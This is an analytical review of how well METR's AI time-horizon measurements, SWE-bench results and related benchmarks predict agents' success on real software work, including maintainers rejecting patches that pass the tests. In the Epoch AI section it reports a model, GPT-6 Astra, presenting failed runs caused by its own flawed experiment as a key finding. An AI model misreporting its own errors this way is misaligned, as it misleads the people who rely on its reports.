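The 44% is also spread among other activities, so a company couldn't hand it to an agent as a separate block of work. In the logs, developers typically stayed with one activity for between 0.3 and 2 minutes before switching, except in planned meetings. The most common pattern was a quick look at email while coding. About 14% of switches away from coding led to documents and another 14% to planning. Some of these switches were distractions, but others gave developers information they needed for the code. An agent that can't get the same information may fail at the coding, even if it writes excellent code on a benchmark. But a person who spends four hours on a METR task also reads, plans and tests during that time, so the suite contains more than the work in the "writing code" row.

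Some activities missing from benchmarks may become unnecessary. Five developers hold meetings partly to divide the work and keep one another informed, so one agent doing all of their work would need fewer meetings. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026) describes some evidence of this from an earlier study, in which developers used ordinary AI assistants to get quick answers without disturbing colleagues, although they still considered their colleagues' answers more reliable. Leaving out status meetings that agents make unnecessary shouldn't count against a benchmark. The call to the accountant would still be necessary, because she knows what she wants from the software and the agent can't learn that from the code.

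Comparing contents can therefore show what benchmarks leave out, but it can't predict how an agent would perform on that work. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues also looked at performance and found that agents were better at self-contained work than at finding information or coordinating with others. However, their evidence on coordination comes from the few benchmarks that include it, and different benchmarks often tested different agents. At the invoicing company, bugs make up 30% of the work and the agent fixes 70% of them. Its success rate on all the work could be anywhere from 21% to 91%, depending on how it does on the rest, which nobody has tested.

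## Tests of whether the time-horizon result holds on other tasks

Running agents on other kinds of tasks tests the time-horizon result more directly than comparing what benchmarks and jobs contain. Such tests bear on two separate claims. The first is that horizons are about as long on other work, so an agent with a four-hour horizon on METR's suite would have a horizon of about four hours elsewhere. The second is that horizons on other work double about as fast as on METR's suite, even if they are much shorter.

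Kwa and colleagues showed that a twofold error in the doubling time affects forecasts more than a twofold error in the starting level. Starting from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 and a doubling time of 218 days, they calculated that AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) after 4.8 years. Halving the starting level would add 0.6 years to that forecast, while doubling the doubling time would add 4.8 years. But the current level matters more to a manager deciding which tasks to give an agent today.

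### Messier tasks in METR's suite

Kwa and colleagues included three checks of external validity in their 2025 paper. For one of them, two contractors and a researcher rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, features that often make real work harder than a benchmark. They marked each factor as present or absent, so a task could score from 0 to 16. These are seven of the factors, with invented examples from the invoicing company:

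| Factor | Example |
|---|---|
| Limited resource | The agent can query a paid tax service only 20 times |
| Irreversible mistakes | Wrong invoices go out to customers |
| Changing environment | Customers keep entering invoices during the repair |
| Unclear cause and effect | The site speeds up after a change, but perhaps only because it is evening |
| Implicit requirements | The repair also has to work for invoices that nobody mentioned |
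| No way to check the answer | No test shows whether the rounding is right |
| Real-time coordination | Two systems have to switch to the new format together |

The tasks scored 3.2 on average, and none scored above 8. By comparison, Kwa and colleagues would give "write a good research paper" a score between 9 and 15.

Even within this fairly clean suite, agents did worse on messy tasks than the tasks' length alone would predict. Each extra point of messiness lowered success by roughly 8%, and messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in success that length did not. However, on tasks of less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner group. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau in the messier group.

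The size of the penalty for messiness is uncertain. Kwa and colleagues chose the factors partly because they expected models of the time to struggle with them, so the penalty may be too large and may not apply to newer models. Messy tasks also tended to be long, and very few short tasks had high messiness scores.

Messiness can also affect people and agents in opposite ways. In one HCAST task, the agent has to find a fact in a folder of research papers. Kwa and colleagues made this messier by giving the files meaningless names and no longer telling the agent which report to look in. The human time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate rose too, from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact phrase "AR report", found nothing because the file used the name "ARA report", and guessed. When it wasn't told which report to look in, it searched more widely.

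### The comparison with SWE-bench Verified

Kwa and colleagues also calculated time horizons on SWE-bench Verified, a filtered set of issues from large open-source projects. They used published results for six models, and based task lengths on annotators' estimates of how long each fix would take an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code.

| Model | Horizon on METR's suite (minutes) | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified (minutes) |
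|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 18.2 | 5.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | 29.0 | 16.9 |
| o1 | 39.2 | 51.2 |

Time horizons grew exponentially on both METR's task suite and SWE-bench Verified, but much faster on SWE-bench Verified. They doubled about every 70 days there, compared with every 143 days on METR's suite for models from 2024. Between Claude 3 Opus and o1, the horizon grew sixfold on METR's tasks and about sixtyfold on SWE-bench Verified.

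The faster growth is probably due in part to poor time estimates for the easy tasks. Annotators had rated the easiest tasks as taking "less than 15 minutes", which Kwa and colleagues converted to 3.9 minutes. METR's contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four of these tasks, a geometric mean of 33 minutes. On two tasks rated at one to four hours, their times were close to the estimate. Underestimating the length of the easy tasks lowered the weaker models' horizons most, which made the trend steeper.

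An error in the human times changes only the level of the time horizon if it is the same at every task length, but it also changes the growth rate if it is larger for short tasks than for long ones. Results on SWE-bench Verified support exponential growth outside METR's suite, but they can't confirm the doubling time. The benchmark is also a fairly similar kind of test to METR's, since its creators kept only clearly specified issues whose solutions a program could check, and human reviewers would reject some of the solutions that pass.

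### Maintainers' time and contractors' time

The third check used real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues, split one in two, and gave them to GPT-4o, the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The repository's maintainers reviewed each solution as they would a colleague's, so the solutions did not have to be ones a program could check. They scored each from 0, for work that needed a fundamental rewrite, to 1, for work they could merge as it was.

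Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, and their times predicted the agents' results much better than the maintainers' times did. One issue asked for simple comments in ten Python files. A maintainer did it in 5 minutes and a contractor in 93, but the agents never completed it in about 30 attempts, which would be more surprising for a 5-minute task than for a 93-minute one. But Claude got full marks every time on another issue that took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 69.

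The contractors often had to look up the tools and statistical methods that the project used. The agents already knew them but struggled with the larger context of a real codebase.

METR advises reading "a two-hour task" as one that takes a newcomer two hours. At the ratios METR measured, a maintainer would finish such a task in 7 to 24 minutes, and a job that takes a maintainer two hours would take a contractor 10 to 36 hours. Someone who estimates a job's length from their own experience of the project and compares it with a published horizon could therefore be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

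But a constant ratio may be the wrong way to convert contractor time into maintainer time. Kwa and colleagues timed both groups on only four issues, and contractors took between 64 and 93 minutes longer on each, whether the maintainer needed 5 minutes or 20. This looks more like a fixed amount of time spent getting to know the project. If so, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer about 30 to 55 minutes, and on a task of several days the difference would hardly matter. The true relationship is probably somewhere between a constant ratio and a constant difference, because larger jobs require more knowledge of the project. Four issues are too few to tell, especially as one of the contractors' solutions still needed changes before the maintainers could merge it. The gap is probably also smaller on METR's own low-context tasks.

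Agents can also fail to save time on work well within their horizon. Maintainers spent 3.5 minutes on average reviewing each agent's attempt. If an issue would take a maintainer five minutes to fix, a successful attempt with an average review saves only 1.5 minutes, which is less than the time lost reviewing one failed attempt.

This check is the closest to real work, and it suggests that METR's time horizons are about the right length if tasks are measured by how long they take contractors. It covered only three models, all from 2024, so it provides no evidence about how fast time horizons are growing.

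### Other domains

In a later METR study, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng found that horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through websites and desktop programs, were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks. Computer-use horizons were growing at a similar rate, though progress in self-driving was slower. If two domains' horizons grow equally fast, a gap of that size is five to seven doublings, which is three to four years at one doubling every seven months, or about two years at one every four months.

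A critic of METR's chart argues in Transformer that agreement between such trends proves little, because many of the other benchmarks also rely on guessed human times, their tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and AI companies train their models for all of them. This is a serious objection to the evidence on growth, because such training could speed up progress on all of these benchmarks and on little else. Shared flaws are a weaker explanation for the large differences in time horizon between benchmarks, since they would tend to make the results more alike.

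In some domains, a time horizon may not mean much. Nguyen and Fithian point out that, for questions about videos, METR found only a weak correlation between how long humans take and how well AI does. An hour-long video takes a person an hour to watch, even though the question may be about a single scene.

The horizon becomes unstable when length hardly affects success, because the formula for the 50% horizon, 2^(a/b), divides by the slope b. Suppose an agent has a slope of 0.05 and succeeds on 55% of one-minute tasks, so the intercept a is about 0.2. Its horizon is 2⁴, or 16 minutes. If its success rate on one-minute tasks rises by five percentage points to 60%, a is about 0.4 and the horizon rises to 2⁸ minutes, more than four hours.

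The same problem may affect much ordinary work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary study based on thousands of evaluations by workers, found that the time a task takes a human was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian. Where human time doesn't predict success, neither the level of METR's time horizon nor its doubling time has a clear counterpart. Models may still be improving quickly at such work, but measuring their progress requires another method.

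Tasks could also be measured by price instead of time. SWE-Lancer, a 2025 benchmark, consists of about 1,400 freelance software jobs from Upwork that paid more than $1 million in total. Measuring an agent's horizon in dollars would make sense only if agents failed more often on better-paid jobs. There is no strong reason to expect this, because a client may pay more for work that is urgent or tedious rather than difficult.

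### Converting human time into difficulty

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's own data on 26 models. They estimated the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, using this formula:

logit p = α − β·θ

Here α is the model's ability, θ is the task's difficulty, and β, which is the same for all models, determines how strongly difficulty affects success. They then fitted a curve f that converts human time into average difficulty. The curve can bend but cannot fall, so longer tasks are never easier on average. Individual tasks can be harder or easier than the curve predicts, and similar tasks can differ from it in the same direction. If f is a straight line on a logarithmic time scale, this is essentially METR's method.

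The fitted curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. As an invented example of how this affects horizons, suppose that each doubling of human time normally adds one unit of difficulty, but the whole stretch from 2 to 30 minutes adds only half a unit. If a model with a two-minute horizon gains half a unit of ability, its horizon rises to 30 minutes, a fifteenfold increase. Another half unit raises it only to about 42 minutes.

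Nguyen and Fithian tested the curve by fitting it to four fifths of the task families and predicting results on the rest. On average, it predicted better than a straight line on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, while the estimates for the strongest models hardly changed. So the flat stretch mostly affects how to interpret the jump in horizons around the time of GPT-4, not the horizons of current agents.

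The models' abilities also grew steadily. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted ability scores on a suitable scale instead of horizons, the chart nearly matched METR's original. METR's trend may track a general ability at such tasks, even where expressing that ability in minutes is misleading. This supports the growth claim for METR's suite, but it doesn't show that the same ability determines success on other work.

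Even within the suite, task length seems to miss much of what makes a task hard for models. If a model's chance of success depended only on a task's length and each run were independent, all of its runs on a task would have the same result about 60% of the time. The actual figure was 83%. Kwa and colleagues found that different models tended to fail on the same tasks even after accounting for length. Something other than length also makes tasks hard or easy, and other work may contain more or less of it.

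The curve also might not stay straight beyond 30 hours, where the suite ends. Some month-long jobs are long mainly because they repeat familiar steps and allow time to correct mistakes. For these jobs the curve might be flat, so a small gain in ability could raise the horizon from days to months. Other long jobs require skills that hardly matter in an afternoon's work, such as choosing a design that will still work after many changes. For those the curve might be steep, and horizons could stall while models kept improving. Nguyen and Fithian warn that checks that assume a straight line would not detect either pattern.

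### How stable the level and the growth rate are

In a November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler examined how errors in the human times affect the horizons. METR's calculation treats each task's human time as exact. Including the uncertainty in these times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error would have a much larger effect, changing horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's baseliners were all faster or slower than typical professionals by an amount equal to the usual spread between people.

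For Claude Opus 4.6, which has a horizon of about 12 hours, this would mean a range of 5 to 28 hours. The small number of long tasks adds separate uncertainty. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the same model.

The doubling time barely changed in ErnestScribbler's variants, as expected, because an error that multiplies all horizons by 2.3 leaves their ratios unchanged. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, hard tasks look too short compared with easy ones, and the true horizons of recent models have grown faster than the chart shows. SWE-bench Verified had the same kind of problem, since its error also depended on task length.

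The choice of statistical method can also affect estimates for new models more than those for old ones. METR corrected a mistake in its use of regularization, a technique that keeps fitted curves from becoming too extreme. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, but had less effect on earlier ones. A 20% reduction is only about a third of a doubling, so it makes little difference to a trend over several years, though it matters more when comparing two recent models.

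Estimates at 80% success are even less certain. METR notes that its curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. If an agent gets better at tasks it usually fails, the fitted curve may become flatter and its 80% horizon may fall, even though it hasn't become worse at easy tasks. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

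A doubling time that is robust to measurement errors can still change. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. This means the doubling time fell from roughly 230 days to 110. The analysis also forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, but she soon considered this much too conservative. Moss found that four reasonable statistical models fitted METR's data about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but very different forecasts.

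The growth rate may also differ on real work. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This is the most direct evidence against applying METR's growth rate to real work, but it covers only four months at one company. It also compares the internal figures with an extrapolation based on other benchmarks, not with METR measurements of the same models.

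The tests give fairly strong reasons not to apply the time horizons METR measured to other work. The doubling time has held up better, both on the messier tasks in METR's suite and on computer-use tasks, but these are all benchmark tasks. The doubling time is a reasonable starting assumption for other clearly defined work that a program can check, and a much weaker one for everything else.

### Why very messy work remains untested

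METR's rules for choosing tasks help explain why none scored above 8 for messiness. For example, the rules discourage scoring that isn't purely automatic, which is one of the 16 messiness factors. Few tasks had severe consequences for a single mistake, and the environment usually changed only when the agent changed it.

The 16 factors also leave out negotiating what the task should be and dealing with the consequences of one's earlier decisions, which are both important parts of software work. Even a task with the maximum score of 16 might include neither.

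Very messy work is also hard to put on a time scale. Suppose the invoicing company asks two developers to "sort out the rounding problem". One talks to the accountants, finds that a small change will satisfy everyone, and finishes in an afternoon. The other discovers that customers in different countries need different rules and spends three weeks on a new design. Both may have done good work, but averaging their times does not give the length of a single task. Testing an agent repeatedly would also require the same accountants, with the same opinions and no memory of earlier attempts, each time.

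The other tests also leave out some difficulties of long software projects. SWE-bench Verified excludes unclear issues. METR's internal issues came from real work and had human reviewers, but most took maintainers 20 minutes or less, and someone had already written down what needed doing.

METR's November 2026 update adds tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America, models did worse on these than on coding. To find out whether models are improving as quickly on judgement tasks as on coding, METR will need results from several generations of models on the same tasks, with people applying the same standard each time.

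## Work that passes the tests and is still rejected by people

An automated grader checks only the parts of an agent's work that its tests cover. Researchers can find out how much this matters by having people judge code that the grader has already scored. Because the tasks and the code stay the same, any difference between the scores comes from the grading.

### METR's comparison on open-source issues

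In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, and three from Hypothesis, a testing tool for Python. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours per issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent never saw the tests they had written for their solutions. METR excluded runs in which the agent had found the human solution on GitHub.

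The agent passed all the tests 38% of the time (95% interval ±19 percentage points). METR's researchers then reviewed one patch (a proposed code change) for each of 15 issues. They used holistic grading, which here meant judging whether the patch as a whole could be merged into the project's official code without substantial further work. Four of the 15 patches had passed the tests, but none was ready to merge.

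| Defect | Patches that passed the tests | Patches that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 1 of 4 | 11 of 11 |
| Too few tests written by the agent | 4 of 4 | 10 of 11 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 3 of 4 | 8 of 9 |
| Formatting or typing errors | 3 of 4 | 8 of 11 |
| Other problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 2 of 4 | 7 of 11 |

Every patch had at least three of these defects. Except for errors in the core function, the defects were about as common in patches that passed the tests as in patches that failed, so test results were a poor guide to the quality of the rest of the work.

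METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a patch mergeable, or 26 minutes if the patch had passed the tests. Those 26 minutes are about a third of the time the original developers spent on a whole issue. The estimates are very rough, because METR's staff made them by comparing each patch with the human solution.

The 38% pass rate is close to what METR's time horizon would predict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour, and these issues took slightly longer, even for developers who knew the code. The horizon therefore predicted reasonably well whether the agent would pass the tests on real issues, but not whether the projects could use the result.

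Reviewers accepted none of the four passing patches, but four are too few to show that they would never accept one. If they accepted half of all passing patches, they would still reject all four about 6% of the time.

### One patch graded both ways

One of the stdlib-js patches was correct and still unacceptable. The task was to write a function that returns part of a text, counting characters as a reader sees them. A computer may store one visible character, such as a family emoji, as several separate codes, and JavaScript's built-in function can cut between them. The new function takes a text, a start and an end. Given "hello", 0 and 3, it returns "hel". Negative numbers count back from the end, so −5 and −2 also give "hel".

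The developers wrote 26 test cases for the function, including cases with empty texts, end points beyond the last character, Chinese and Hindi words, and emoji with different skin tones. The agent's function lists all the boundaries between visible characters and uses that list to decide where to cut. It passes every test, so an automatic grader gives it full marks, and METR agreed that the core function was correct.

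METR still found the other four kinds of defect in the patch. The agent hadn't written adequate tests of its own, the documentation fell short of the project's standards, the formatting had problems, and the code was longer than necessary. The agent wrote its own method for counting visible characters, although the project already has a function that does this. It also added checks on the type of each input, which METR considered redundant, and checked whether the number of characters was zero immediately after a line that makes this number at least one.

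None of this affects the tests, but later developers have to read the extra code, and future improvements to the shared counting function won't apply to the agent's version. The patch therefore scores 1 under automatic grading and 0 under holistic grading. METR estimated that someone could fix it in 15 minutes, so a patch that scores 0 can still be nearly finished.

Tests can also be too strict. Another stdlib-js issue asked for a function that applies an operation to each element of a list. The agent's version returned the list, while the developers' version returned nothing. The instructions didn't specify what to return. No test checked this, but if one had, the agent would have failed for making a reasonable choice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes this problem in benchmarks built from open-source projects, where developers often write tests to check one specific change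 rather than every valid solution.

### Maintainers' decisions on SWE-bench patches

The reviewers in the 2025 comparison worked for METR, not for the projects. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues, about a fifth of the benchmark. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

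The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally do, and could accept each one or request changes. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch. They had no access to the automatic checks that projects usually run, but METR told them that the patches had passed a grader built from tests. METR also made the review more lenient than usual by asking them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write proper ones.

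METR counted every patch that failed the automatic grader as one the maintainers would reject. To check this assumption, METR had the maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and they found valid patches for only one issue. Overly strict tests therefore had little effect here, perhaps because people had already screened SWE-bench Verified for such tests.

Across the five models, about 56% of attempts passed the tests, but the maintainers would have merged only about 21%, a gap of 35 percentage points. Some of this gap reflects how strict or inconsistent the maintainers were. METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. This correction reduced the gap to 24 points, which still means maintainers would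 have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed.

Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the reported problem or broke other parts of the code, so the tests had missed ordinary bugs. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Better tests could catch many of the bugs, but needless complexity is much harder to test for.

The reasons for rejection also changed from model to model. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 issues, up from 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the share of its patches that maintainers accepted hardly rose. Many issues had moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly in code quality, and passed the tests on only three more issues. The gains in test score therefore did not reflect how much the usability or quality of the patches had improved.

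### The effect on a time horizon

METR also calculated time horizons from both sets of grades:

| Model | Horizon by automatic grading (minutes) | Horizon by maintainers' decisions (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 4 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 8 |

A moderate drop in success can shorten a horizon this much because success declines slowly as tasks get longer. The invented agent with a = 4.8 and b = 0.6 has a 50% horizon of 256 minutes. If reviewers reject 40% of its passing work, whatever the task length, it has to pass the tests about 83% of the time for them to accept half of its work (0.83 × 0.6 ≈ 0.5). It passes that often on 40-minute tasks, so its 50% horizon falls to 40 minutes. If reviewers rejected more than half of the passing work, the agent would have no 50% horizon, because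 even a perfect test score would leave it below 50%.

The eight-minute figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is imprecise. METR used the benchmark's own estimates of human time, which are unreliable for easy tasks. The tasks also cover a narrow range of lengths, and some of the horizons fall outside it. And METR appears to have used the maintainers' decisions without correcting for the human patches they rejected. If so, the 50% merge rate that defines an agent's horizon is a demanding standard, because the maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches.

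These results also don't justify dividing METR's published horizons by six. Those horizons come from a different task suite with different scoring programs, and success on some of its tasks, such as making a model run better, depends less on whether another developer would like the code.

The study provides little evidence about growth. The maintainers' merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, the maintainers' rate rose faster than the test score. METR considers its finding of lower horizons robust but draws no firm conclusion about the doubling time.

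### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI graded models by hand on its own work. The project grew out of its *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), in which researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job. AI failed every task he tried.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, extended the idea to other work at the institute. Six models attempted 11 tasks, which Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, group into five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help. Epoch graded the results against a list of requirements it would also apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to AI.

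In that October round, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead at 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on newer models in November. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. No model met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so the index does not reflect the 17-point difference between them.

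Work can average 82% and still fail every task, because it has to meet all of a task's requirements to be acceptable. The patches in METR's 2025 comparison had the same problem. Many of their defects were easy to fix, but a single defect was enough to stop a merge.

The most serious faults were in research. Models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempt and struggled to identify the most important findings. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. According to Hong and colleagues, Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the other models' capabilities. A program that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced results could easily have passed this work.

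Hong found that models also preferred their own output to better human work, which affects whether they could replace human reviewers. METR suggested in 2025 that AI judges might provide useful training signals for work that tests can't check, but a judge with this bias could reinforce the model's faults.

Epoch's evaluation supports METR's results less directly than another review of patches would, because Epoch did not compare two grades for the same output and only part of the work was software. No model met the standard on any task, but the tasks are harder than Epoch's workload as a whole. Epoch had already removed a basic chart task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

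### Objections to the human grades

Reviewers disagree about what is good enough, and the maintainers in METR's study rejected almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had once merged. METR corrects for this on average, but the correction may be too small if maintainers recognized some of those patches and accepted them for that reason. A more lenient measure gave a similar result. Maintainers estimated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and METR counted 80% or more as success. About 85% of human patches met that threshold, but the models' scores were still only about half as high as under automatic grading. Maintainers did not appear to become harsher as they reviewed more patches for the same issue.

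It is more certain that the gap exists than how large it is. After the correction, it was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the difference could come from the projects or from the individual maintainers.

A stronger objection is that the agents got only one attempt. Human contributors usually revise their work after a review, and the human patches in the study were finished versions that the projects had already accepted. METR agrees that the comparison is unequal and doesn't claim that agents can't produce mergeable code. It suggests measuring how long people and agents take to reach a finished patch, including review and revision. That would be more useful to a company that reviews all its code than the share of first attempts it can merge. But the first attempt matters more when the claim is that an agent can do the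 work alone, because nobody is there to request changes.

Better instructions might also close part of the gap, and METR thinks they could solve many of the problems with code quality and project standards. But in the 2025 comparison, 11 of the 15 patches had formatting or typing errors even though METR had told the agent to run the project's formatting checks. Those instructions didn't mention the project's documentation, however, and the agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now an old model. Neither study shows how much a current agent would gain from a full list of a project's requirements. Such a list would probably help less with patches that don't fix the bug.

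Models have improved a great deal since both METR studies. The newest model in the maintainer study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the finding that maintainers would reject half of passing patches may not hold for agents in late 2026. If the study were repeated on the same benchmark, the results would be hard to interpret. OpenAI warns in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that the benchmark is increasingly contaminated, meaning models may have seen its tasks or solutions in training. A model that reproduced the official fix from its training data could satisfy both the tests and the maintainers. Epoch's November results show that the best models still fall short of a human standard on some work, but they don't provide a newer rejection rate for passing patches.

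Standards also vary between projects. The projects in METR's studies are large and well established, and their code needs to be consistent because many people work on it. A script that one person will use for a week needs much less documentation, so more of an agent's work on it would be acceptable. METR adds that open-source projects may change their standards as agents write and review more of the code.

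### The limits of regrading

The two METR studies are strong evidence that automatic grading was too lenient for the models they tested, at least if the goal is code that an established project can merge without changes. They can't show how agents would do on tasks outside the benchmarks. METR chose the 2025 issues partly because they came with tests, and it notes that such issues may be more clearly defined than ordinary ones. The same is true of SWE-bench Verified.

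At the invoicing company, the agent passed the tests on 28 of 40 bugs. If the developers would accept only half of those repairs, its success rate on bugs would fall from 70% to 35%. Since bugs make up 30% of the work, its success rate on the whole year's work would be between 10.5% and 80.5%, instead of between 21% and 91%. The range would still be 70 points wide, and to narrow it, the company would have to try the agent on something other than bugs.

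## Experiments with unclear requirements and simulated colleagues

Each of the invoicing company's 40 bug reports describes what is wrong, but for much of their other work, developers first have to learn from other people what the software should do. Researchers can test this part of the job by removing some of the instructions from a benchmark task and letting the agent ask for them. If the code and tests stay the same, any change in the success rate must come from the missing information or the conversation.

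### The same task with details removed

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how agents handle unclear requirements, using the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. In three conditions, agents got the full issue, a short summary that left out most code snippets and error messages, or the same summary plus a simulated user they could question. GPT-4o played the user and could see the full issue and the list of files that needed changing.

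All six models did worst with the summary alone and best with the full issue. Asking questions made up much of the loss. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on full issues and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. But the prompt for this condition required agents to ask them.

Most agents asked too few questions when asking was optional. Vijayvargiya and colleagues randomly gave agents either a full issue or a summary of one, and told them they could ask if anything was unclear. Sonnet 4 asked nothing on 44% of the summaries and asked needlessly on 8% of the full issues. When told that questions were critical to success, it asked nothing on only 18% of the summaries. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any prompt. These rates may slightly understate how often agents asked, because they count only questions in the first three turns. The summaries were also vaguer than most unclear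 issues from real users, which usually include some technical detail.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed only one or two details per task and ran agents to see whether each omission mattered. Their software tasks came from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of repairs in large codebases. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 81% of its runs and did about as well as with full instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and gained nothing from asking. In a separate test on tool-use tasks, Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when the prompt described a user waiting to help and 124 when it described a busy executive. Its gain from asking fell from 26 to 17 percentage points. Replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could hurt performance more than deleting it, because agents guessed confidently instead of noticing a gap.

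Some gaps in the requirements become visible only during the work. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five hidden "blockers" (missing values, ambiguous requests or contradictions). On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the instructions. On the software tasks, it asked about 35% of the blockers and solved 9% of the tasks, compared with 69% when it had the answers to all the blockers from the start.

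Much of that collapse comes from how Trinh and colleagues built the tasks. They kept only tasks that agents almost never passed without asking, and an agent had to resolve every blocker to pass. If an agent has an independent 35% chance of asking about each of four blockers, it asks about all four in only 1.5% of its runs (0.35⁴). It would need an 84% chance for each blocker to ask about all four in half of its runs. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that these agents overlooked most gaps, but it can't reliably show how often they would fail in ordinary work. Training may also reduce the weakness. When Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask better questions, it solved more tasks, including in the domain it had not trained on.

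The timing of clarification also matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that an answer about the goal lost nearly all its value once an agent had done 10% of the work, while an answer about which data to use still helped up to about the halfway point. Agents that got an answer of any kind after that point did worse than agents that never asked.

### Requirements that emerge in conversation

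In these experiments the agent gets an incomplete task description, though real clients often start with much less detail. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) turns 75 benchmark tasks into conversations in which a simulated user makes a vague request, inspects the agent's code and reveals further requirements one at a time. The paper bases this user on the most common type in a collection of real coding sessions, an experienced developer who writes short messages and criticizes details.

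The best models solved about half of the original tasks and about a quarter of the conversational versions. Failing to discover what the user wanted was only a small part of the problem. By the end, the strongest agents' code appeared to address more than 90% of the goals on average. In the failed runs, about a third of the faults were ordinary bugs, and another third were requirements the user had mentioned but the agent never implemented. In about 12% of cases, the simulated user had never mentioned the requirement, so the benchmark caused some of the failures.

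A more accommodating user helped only a little. When the simulated user provided requirements on request, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each solved 29% of the tasks, compared with 23% and 25% with the critical user played by the same model. Most of the fall from 50% therefore seems to come from spreading the work over a conversation rather than from the user's temperament.

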